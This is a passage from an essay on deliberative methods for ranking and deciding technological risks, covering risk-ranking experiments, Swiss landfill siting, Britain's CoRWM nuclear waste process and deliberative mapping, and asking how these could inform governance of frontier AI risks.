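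In the school and county tests, the holistic rankings were reasonably consistent with the calculated ones, so people were not ranking the risks at random. Participants were also satisfied. On a scale from 0 to 6, the risk managers gave their group's ranking 4.8, and the lay people in the county test gave about 5 when asked whether a real organisation should use such rankings.

The reason agreement rose is less clear. Willis and colleagues suggest that the sheets and discussions corrected misconceptions and helped people work out what they valued. In the national test, rankings moved slightly closer to the figures on the sheets, and participants said the groups had welcomed different opinions. But in all three tests, people's final private rankings followed the group's ranking more closely than their own first attempt. In the county test, the group's ranking had about five times as much influence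 as the first attempt. As in a Delphi study, this could be learning or conformity. A comparison group that read the sheets but never talked would have helped separate the two.

The three groups in the national test also ranked the risks similarly, which is some evidence that parallel panels agree, although all three had the same organisers and sheets. I calculated correlations of 0.78 to 0.88 between the groups from their published rankings. All three put pandemic influenza first or second and cyberattacks ninth or tenth.

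Participants disagreed most about terrorists setting off a nuclear weapon, which the three groups ranked first, third and sixth. Individual rankings were spread almost evenly from top to bottom. Some people argued that only a state had ever used nuclear weapons, and others that weapons keep improving and spreading, so someone would eventually use one. The experts were no more certain, since the sheet for this risk had the widest ranges of the ten. Agreement and consistency were also lower in the school test for a set of risks with high variance. Nuclear terrorism, where the method produced the least agreement, is probably more like an AI catastrophe than anything else the researchers tested.

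On other dangers, the sheets seem to have reduced the influence of dread. Participants ranked hurricanes, earthquakes and pandemics above every kind of terrorism, while four of the six main threats in the Department of Homeland Security's strategy involved terrorism. Hurricane Sandy struck between the first and second sessions, but concern about hurricanes did not rise by more than chance could explain, although with 26 people the study could have detected only a very large effect. *Examining the Effectiveness of Risk Elicitations* (2019) compares the method with a nationally representative survey and finds that it gave better-informed rankings with less sign of bias. That is encouraging, but "better informed" can only mean closer to the experts' evidence, so careful readers of the sheets will repeat any mistakes the experts make.

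### A summary sheet for one AI risk

Nobody seems to have used the method on frontier AI. A sheet for an engineered pandemic, one of the most feared risks, might begin like this, with invented numbers to show the format.

| Entry | Content |
|---|---|
| Scope | Someone releases a pathogen that they could not have made without a frontier model |
| Chance per year | 1 in 10,000 (low 1 in a million, high 1 in 100) |
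| Deaths in one attack | 10 million |
| Average deaths per year | 1,000 (low 10, high 100,000) |
| Economic damage | Trillions of dollars, over several years |
| Other harm | Closed schools, mental illness, weakened governments |
| Who is at risk | Nearly everyone, including people who never use AI |
| Personal control | Very little |
| Time from exposure to illness | Days to weeks |
| Scientific understanding | Good for natural pandemics, poor for how much a model helps an attacker |
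| Existing protection | Safeguards on models, checks on orders for synthetic DNA, disease monitoring |
| Date | December 2026, to be revised after each major model release |

The later pages would explain, step by step, how a model's answer could lead to an outbreak, leaving out anything an attacker could use. This seems feasible, since experts wrote the sheets on nuclear and anthrax attacks without using classified or sensitive information. The pages would also have to describe the benefits people might lose if a government restricted models to reduce the risk. Otherwise participants could say how worried they were but not how much danger was tolerable.

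The chance per year is the hardest entry to fill in. The range here is wide, but no wider than the real disagreements about AI catastrophe. A single best estimate can be very misleading when the range is this wide. If the low, best and high figures are equally credible, the average chance is about 1 in 300, which gives almost 34,000 expected deaths a year. A participant who looked only at the best estimate would expect 1,000.

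The experts should report their disagreement instead of averaging it away. They could show how many of them support each figure and why, and give separate estimates for slow and rapid AI progress, as LEAP did. Participants could then rank the risks twice, once with the low figure and once with the high one. If the pandemic comes first both times, the disagreement about its probability doesn't affect the ranking. If it falls from first to eighth, officials know which estimate to spend money on improving. In a 2000 progress report, Morgan and colleagues similarly argue that decision-makers need a "thick description" of where people agreed and disagreed, not just the final list.

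### Overlapping risks and changing models

Someone would also have to shorten the list. The experts' Delphi study covered 24 AI risks, at least ten more than people can comfortably rank in a session. Some of them overlap, such as dangerous capabilities with weapons and cyberattacks. "Competitive dynamics" is more a cause of other risks than a separate disaster, so counting the deaths it leads to would count many of them twice.

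The way experts divide risks into categories can change the ranking. Suppose that misuse of AI causes 40,000 expected deaths and accidents cause 20,000. Misuse ranks first, but if the experts split it into four risks of 10,000 deaths each, accidents rank first, even though the expected deaths are the same. In *Categorizing Risks for Risk Ranking*, the Carnegie Mellon team recommends that most organisations start by grouping risks by the event or pollutant that sets off the harm, then adjust the categories. For AI, that might mean separating attacks by people, accidents, and models acting against their developers' wishes. Ideally, the team would repeat the ranking with different categories, but it doubts that agencies have the money or patience.

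Frontier AI also changes faster than anyone can write sheets. Morgan and colleagues call writing them "very labor intensive", and the experts behind the ten national sheets reviewed over 400 reports and publications. A sheet can also become outdated quickly. Cyberattacks ranked low in 2012, when nobody writing a sheet would have allowed for a model as good at hacking as OpenAI's Astra.

Agencies might be able to update the calculated ranking when the facts change without calling the citizens back. The calculation needs only the participants' weights and the values on the sheets, and the weights will probably change more slowly than the models do. If a new model makes an attack ten times more likely, an official could put the new figure into the formula and have a revised ranking the same day. But people choose weights with a certain range of harm in mind. Someone who gave deaths a modest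 weight when the worst risk on the list killed 10,000 people might want a much larger one when it could kill a billion. The citizens would have to meet again after a change that big, and nobody has tested how long their weights stay valid between meetings.

### From a ranking to a budget

Minard calls it a serious mistake for officials to treat a ranking as a budget. A ranking shows which risks worry people more, but not how much more, or whether anyone can reduce them at a reasonable price. Lundberg likewise concludes in the RAND dissertation that priorities should depend on which policies reduce risk the most for a given cost. For AI, experts would need to write a second set of sheets on measures such as outside audits or stockpiles of masks, and citizens would have to rank those too.

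*Augmenting the Deliberative Method for Ranking Risks* describes how staff at the Department of Homeland Security used a modified version of the method to compare cross-border threats ranging from terrorism to invasive species. But the school, county and national tests of the method measured agreement, consistency and satisfaction, and none measured whether budgeting by the ranking prevented more harm than the officials' usual way of choosing.

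## Hybrid procedures for nuclear waste and other technology decisions

Decisions about waste are a harder test than ranking risks with the Carnegie Mellon method, because some town has to take the waste, while the people who ranked risks did not have to live next to the result. *Democracy and Environmental Decision-Making* (Rippe and Schaber, 1999) describes how such a decision went wrong in Lancaster, a small town in Massachusetts where state officials wanted to build an incinerator. At a public hearing, experts explained why the plant was necessary and how risky it was, and an angry couple accused them of killing the town's children. Lancaster fought the plan and won, but it then had to buy into an incinerator elsewhere, and nobody explored the recycling that residents had wanted.

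A hybrid design gives experts and citizens separate but linked tasks in one decision. It usually brings citizens in much earlier than the hearing did, when the experts had already settled on a plan and residents could only accept it or fight it.

### Analysis and deliberation in turns

The best-known case for such designs is in the National Academies' *Understanding Risk* (1996), the work of a committee of the US National Research Council. Agencies had tended to treat the description of a risk as a summary that scientists write at the end of their research. The committee thought it should start from the decision people face, and that analysis and deliberation should alternate. Analysts use systematic methods to answer factual questions. People then discuss the answers, which usually gives the analysts new questions. For a landfill, the exchange might look like this:

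| Step | What citizens tell experts | What experts tell citizens |
|---|---|---|
| Defining the problem | They want less waste, not just a place to put it | How much waste recycling could remove |
| Choosing options and outcomes | Lorry noise matters as well as clean water | Which sites are geologically possible |
| Gathering information | Which fields flood in spring | How likely each site is to leak, and how sure they are |
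| Summing up | What the draft summary leaves out | A summary that covers those points |

The committee admitted that nobody had carefully evaluated many of its examples and that success had no clear definition. It also took complaints about cost seriously and advised agencies to fit the procedure to the decision.

### Renn's cooperative discourse

The German sociologist Ortwin Renn had already turned a similar idea into a fixed procedure, the cooperative discourse. Renn (1993) describes early uses in West German energy planning and in a dispute over sewage sludge in New Jersey. It has three steps:

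1. Analysts interview interest groups about what matters to them and arrange the answers in a "value tree", in which a broad value such as health branches into specific ones such as clean well water. Each group corrects its own tree. The analysts then merge the trees into one that all the groups approve.
2. Experts in groups of three or four judge how each option performs on each value. The groups then meet, and the further a group is from the median, the more it has to justify its answer. They end with either an agreement or a record of where they differ.
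3. Randomly chosen citizens study the options and the experts' judgements, decide how much each value matters and recommend an option.

In the Carnegie Mellon method, experts choose the attributes that describe each risk. In cooperative discourse, interest groups choose them before the experts estimate anything, so an expert can't leave out lorry noise just because it is hard to measure. Citizens, rather than the interest groups, judge the options. *Abfallpolitik im kooperativen Diskurs* (Renn, Kastenholz and colleagues, 1998) compares the interest groups to witnesses and the citizens to jurors. Citizens can change their minds more freely than lobbyists, who may have to answer to an employer if they give up a position.

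### A landfill in Aargau

Renn tested the procedure in the early 1990s in the Swiss canton of Aargau, which needed a site for a landfill. The organisers invited citizens from twelve communities with potentially suitable sites, and one community refused. Citizens from the other eleven met for six months in four committees. At the start, 80% of participants thought their own community was unsuitable, and many suspected that the exercise was a psychological trick to calm people down.

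All four committees recommended Schinznach. *Habermas fightin' waste* (Keller and Poferl, 2000) reports that there were 104 citizens and 13 possible sites. If each committee had picked a site at random, the chance of all four agreeing would have been about 1 in 2,200. Their agreement is some of the best evidence that parallel panels can reach the same answer, though all four had the same organisers and expert judgements. They agreed less about the runner-up, with two committees choosing Dietwil, one Abtwil and one Uezwil.

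Each committee then sent representatives to a joint committee, where the agreement nearly collapsed when those from the top-ranked communities began to defend their home towns. The joint committee eventually ranked Schinznach first, and the canton's administrators accepted the recommendation.

Rippe and Schaber report that 30% of the participants thought of the procedure as a game because they were only giving advice. Participants from Schinznach might have been less willing to nominate their own area if their vote had been binding. Rippe and Schaber still oppose giving such panels real power, because interest groups would then try to capture them. Courts protect juries from this fairly well by choosing jurors at random, limiting outside contact and dismissing them after one case, but a panel that meets for six months would be harder to protect.

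Agreement on a site also does not make it safe. Keller and Poferl describe a newspaper article on the Aargau case that ended with the question of whether the landfill would still be safe in 20 years. The article also reported that insurers hesitated to cover such sites.

Keller and Poferl mainly object to separating facts from values. Between 1991 and 1993, a Berlin research centre brought industry, scientists, officials and environmental groups together to assess crops genetically engineered to resist weedkiller. The environmental groups walked out before the end, and the organisers concluded that the science was clear and that genetic engineering posed no special risks. The organisers may well have been right about the science, but someone worried mainly about farmers' dependence on seed companies had little reason to stay for a debate about special risks.

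### How Britain chose to bury its nuclear waste

The largest hybrid procedure so far dealt with Britain's nuclear waste. Protests had defeated one plan after another since the 1970s, and in 1997, after a long public inquiry, the government rejected a plan for an underground laboratory near Sellafield, the main nuclear site. That left Britain with no long-term plan for about 478,000 cubic metres of existing and expected waste.

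In 2003 the government appointed the Committee on Radioactive Waste Management (CoRWM), whose members had a mix of scientific, social and environmental backgrounds. Its budget was £4,887,000, according to the trade magazine Nuclear Engineering International. CoRWM started without a fixed list of options and even considered firing the waste into space, whereas NASA's forums had let citizens choose between two missions but not question whether to fly one. CoRWM's *Managing our radioactive waste safely* (2006) explains what it did.

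The committee based its assessment on Renn's model. It drew up 27 criteria after consulting the public, and about 70 specialists scored the shortlisted options on them. Four citizens' panels, each with 12 to 16 people, met three times and spent most of a day questioning specialists. The panels then said how much each main criterion mattered, as did 1,305 school pupils and 568 discussion groups that had read a short guide. About 5,000 people took part altogether.

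In Renn's model, the randomly chosen citizens make the final judgement. CoRWM's members kept that job for themselves and set the final weights after reading what the public had said:

| Criterion | Weight |
|---|---|
| Public safety in the first 300 years | 23.3% |
| Security against theft and attack | 23.3% |
| Costs and work passed on to later generations | 16.0% |
| Flexibility to change course later | 16.0% |
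| Safety of the workforce | 7.7% |
| Harm to the environment | 7.1% |
| Ease of implementation | 4.0% |
| Amenity, such as noise and traffic | 1.7% |
| Jobs and the local economy | 0.9% |

These are "swing weights", which depend on how much the options differ as well as on how much people care. Price may matter a lot to someone buying a car, but it deserves little weight if all the cars cost about the same. This is the correct way to calculate the weights, but it makes the result hard for outsiders to check. The citizens' panels, pupils and discussion groups all rated the environment among the most important issues, and the committee gave it a weight of 7.1%. Nobody can tell from that number whether the members cared less about the environment or thought the options would affect it similarly.

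Burying the waste scored higher than storing it, mainly because burial would leave less work for future generations and be safer if society stopped looking after the waste. The committee then tested whether different scores and weights would change the ranking. Burial stayed ahead when members halved the weight on future burdens, and storage would have scored higher only if the weight on flexibility had risen from 16% to about 35%. In the harshest test, which used scores and weights based on environmental groups' views, burial scored only slightly higher than underground stores.

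But the calculation covered only the first 300 years, because regulators were unlikely to believe that anyone could guarantee control of a store for longer. It therefore gave no weight to leaks thousands of years later, which worried many opponents of burial. Members considered this danger separately, by questioning specialists and comparing the options as a whole, and most were confident that burial would be safe.

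In July 2006 the committee recommended burying the waste 200 to 1,000 metres underground and storing it securely until a repository was ready. It also wanted communities to volunteer as hosts, with a right to withdraw up to a set point, and elected bodies to ratify the key decisions.

The public and the committee disagreed on one big question, which was when to close the repository. Many citizens wanted to leave it open for up to 300 years in case someone needed to get the waste out. The committee members unanimously preferred to close it early, partly because most of them doubted that anyone would ever remove the waste. They could not agree on whether a host community should be allowed to overrule them, so they left that undecided.

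### What the critics said

Some scientists thought CoRWM gave science too low a priority. David Ball, a risk specialist who resigned from the committee in 2005, argued in *Deliberating Over Britain's Nuclear Waste* that it had adopted a science strategy late, under outside pressure, and had made poor use of experts, including social scientists. The chair, Gordon MacKerron, told Nuclear Engineering International that the committee had deliberately put off most of the science because most options failed for other reasons. Burial under the seabed, for example, was technically feasible but would have broken international treaties.

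MacKerron's reply is reasonable for the first round of elimination, where a lot of detailed research would have been wasted. It is less convincing on public trust, and CoRWM accepted that it had not explained the role of science well at first. But the delay doesn't seem to have damaged the scores much. The Royal Society's *CoRWM*, a response to the specialists' scores, found them generally reasonable, with a few exceptions and some misgivings about how the committee had summarised them.

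Dietz and Morton (2011), in *Strategic appraisal of environmental risks*, thought that using probabilities explicitly would have improved the treatment of uncertainty. Morton had helped run the scoring, in which specialists tried to agree on scores. The committee tested what happened if those scores were wrong. Such tests can show that a different score could change the ranking, but not how likely that score is.

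Most environmental groups opposed burial throughout the process. Greenpeace (2006) objected that the draft made burial look like the first priority, when better packaging and storage were more urgent. Most other participants supported the draft. *Nuclear risk management on stage*, by consultants who had worked on the scoring, calls the recommendations "remarkably well-received".

### Cumbria says no

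The UK government accepted burial as its policy in its *Response to the Report and Recommendations* (2006). When the committee members' terms ended in 2007, it formed a new committee with a "strengthened scientific and technical make up" (WiredGov, 2007). This was in effect a concession to the critics, but the policy stayed the same.

In 2008 the government invited communities to volunteer. Two borough councils in Cumbria, Copeland and Allerdale, did so together with the county council. In January 2013 both boroughs voted to continue, but the county's cabinet voted 7–3 to stop. The government had promised to go ahead only if both levels of local government agreed, so the search in Cumbria ended. The county's leader argued that the area's geology was not the best in the country, and councillors also worried that the right to withdraw was not yet in law.

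The government began a new search in 2018. Four areas joined, and two had dropped out by mid-2025. The remaining two were both in Cumbria.

### Deliberative mapping

Renn's model and CoRWM's version of it mostly leave the facts to experts. Researchers at University College London and the University of Sussex designed deliberative mapping to avoid this division. The STEPS Centre's *Methods vignettes* explains that citizens and specialists compare the same options in parallel, each group according to its own priorities, and meet partway through to question each other.

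Participants usually give every option a pessimistic and an optimistic score on each criterion. Suppose one option scores between 50 and 60 overall and another between 20 and 80. Comparing only their midpoints, 55 and 50, would favor the first option but leave out that the second could turn out far better or far worse.

The researchers first applied the method to Britain's shortage of donor kidneys. Four groups of citizens and a set of specialists compared options such as better transplant services, a change in donation law and organs from pigs. The procedure recorded both agreement and disagreement, and was not meant to produce a single winner. CoRWM tried the method in 2004 and decided not to use all of it, but the trial convinced the committee that citizens could cope with the subject.

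In 2012 another team used deliberative mapping to compare climate engineering (deliberate large-scale intervention in the climate) with other responses to climate change. Bellamy, Chilvers and Vaughan (2014), in *Deliberative Mapping of options for tackling climate change*, found that citizens and specialists agreed to a surprising extent, and that both groups rated climate engineering below cutting emissions. But the trial was very small. UKERC's *Deliberative mapping of options for tackling climate change* lists 13 citizens and 12 specialists, and only two of the specialists came to the joint session. Most specialists never had to defend their scores to the citizens, although that exchange is supposed to be the method's main advantage.

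Letting citizens score technical performance is also risky, since untrained people forecast very badly in the persuasion tournament. A safer version would let citizens question the experts' scores without replacing them. Switzerland has tried something like this for nuclear waste. Emmenegger (2026) studies a panel of lay people in Zurich North-East who took part in the technical safety evaluation after the national waste body listed the region as a possible site.

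### How the cases compare

| | Aargau | CoRWM | Climate trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | Six months of meetings | 32 months | Summer and autumn of 2012 |
| Citizens | 104 | About 5,000, with about 60 in panels | 13 |
| Stability | Four committees chose the same site | Burial stayed first in nearly every test | Citizens and specialists broadly agreed |
| Acceptance | Joint committee wavered, then agreed | Wide support, but not from most environmental groups | No decision to accept |
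| Influence | Administrators accepted the site | National policy since 2006, but no repository | No direct effect on a decision |

The table omits accuracy because nobody can score it. A repository has to work for hundreds of thousands of years, so outside reviewers such as the Royal Society can find mistakes in the reasoning but can't compare the answer with the outcome. It is more encouraging that the results are stable and that the British government still upholds CoRWM's recommendations after 20 years.

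CoRWM's budget was a little under £1,000 per participant, which is small compared with the tens of billions of pounds a repository will cost. Involve's *Deliberative mapping* rates that method's cost as medium, with meetings and workshops over several months. The time required is a greater burden than the money, both for organisers and for citizens with jobs and families, so Rippe and Schaber would reserve citizens' panels for exceptionally controversial questions.

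### Bad design or weak politicians

Keller and Poferl report that about half of German environmental mediations failed. Supporters of these procedures seldom blamed the basic idea, and instead blamed unsuitable subjects, poor organisation or politicians who ignored results they had promised to accept. That defence can excuse almost any failure, so it helps to look at what went wrong in each case.

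Some of the problems were clearly design flaws that better organisers could probably have fixed. CoRWM started on the science late, and its safety workshop had too few specialists from environmental groups, which may have made the experts look more united than they were. The climate trial's joint session was nearly empty.

Politicians were to blame for other problems. CoRWM had insisted that its conclusions applied only to waste that already existed or was unavoidable, and that new nuclear power stations would need a separate process. But in 2008 the government relied on the repository plan when it approved new stations. People who had taken part to help deal with existing waste could fairly complain that the government had used their work to justify creating more.

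Cumbria is harder to classify as simply a failure of follow-through, because CoRWM had recommended that communities be free to say no, and one did. But in 2006 CoRWM had left open who counted as the community, who could withdraw, and how communities should relate to elected councils. These questions were still unsettled seven years later, when two boroughs said yes, their county said no, and the whole search stopped. The failure was therefore partly in the design, which left unclear how the procedure would connect with local politics. *Inclusive Risk Governance* (Renn and Schweizer 2008) includes a link between participants and the people who carry out decisions among its conditions for success.

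### Which parts could keep up with frontier AI

CoRWM spent about 20 of its 32 months preparing by collecting information, shortening the list of options and working out how to assess them. It spent another year on the assessment, the recommendations and the report. Within that year, the main decisions took five weeks and ten days of meetings.

A government could do most of the preparation in advance by recruiting a citizens' panel and teaching its members the basics, then call them back when a decision came up, as CoRWM did. Landemore and Tang's proposed assembly on the pace of AI could work this way too, though a global one would take longer to set up.

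Sensitivity tests like CoRWM's would also save time. Suppose officials know that a ranking will change only when the probability of an AI-assisted pandemic passes 0.2%. They would need to recall the panel if a new model raised the estimate from 0.01% to 0.3%, but not if it raised it to 0.05%. The threshold for recalling the panel should allow for uncertainty in the estimates, since experts could easily be wrong by more than the differences between these figures.

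CoRWM was able to recommend safe interim storage before settling where the waste would finally go. The equivalent for a new AI model would be to limit access to a few trusted users until the experts and citizens had finished. Storage was a fairly easy choice because nobody was losing money while the waste was stored. A company with a restricted model would lose sales to its rivals, so the limit would need a fixed end date and would work much better if it applied to the rivals too.

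Local consent is the feature of nuclear waste siting least likely to transfer to frontier AI risk, because a town can refuse a repository and the waste can go elsewhere, but a town can't opt out of a risk such as a pandemic.

The citizens' own discussions are also difficult to shorten. The pupils and discussion groups gave less weight than the citizens' panels to flexibility and to burdens on future generations. CoRWM suggested this may have been because the pupils and groups had less opportunity to deliberate. If so, a panel that met for a single evening would give a government an answer sooner, but it might give less weight to burdens on future generations.
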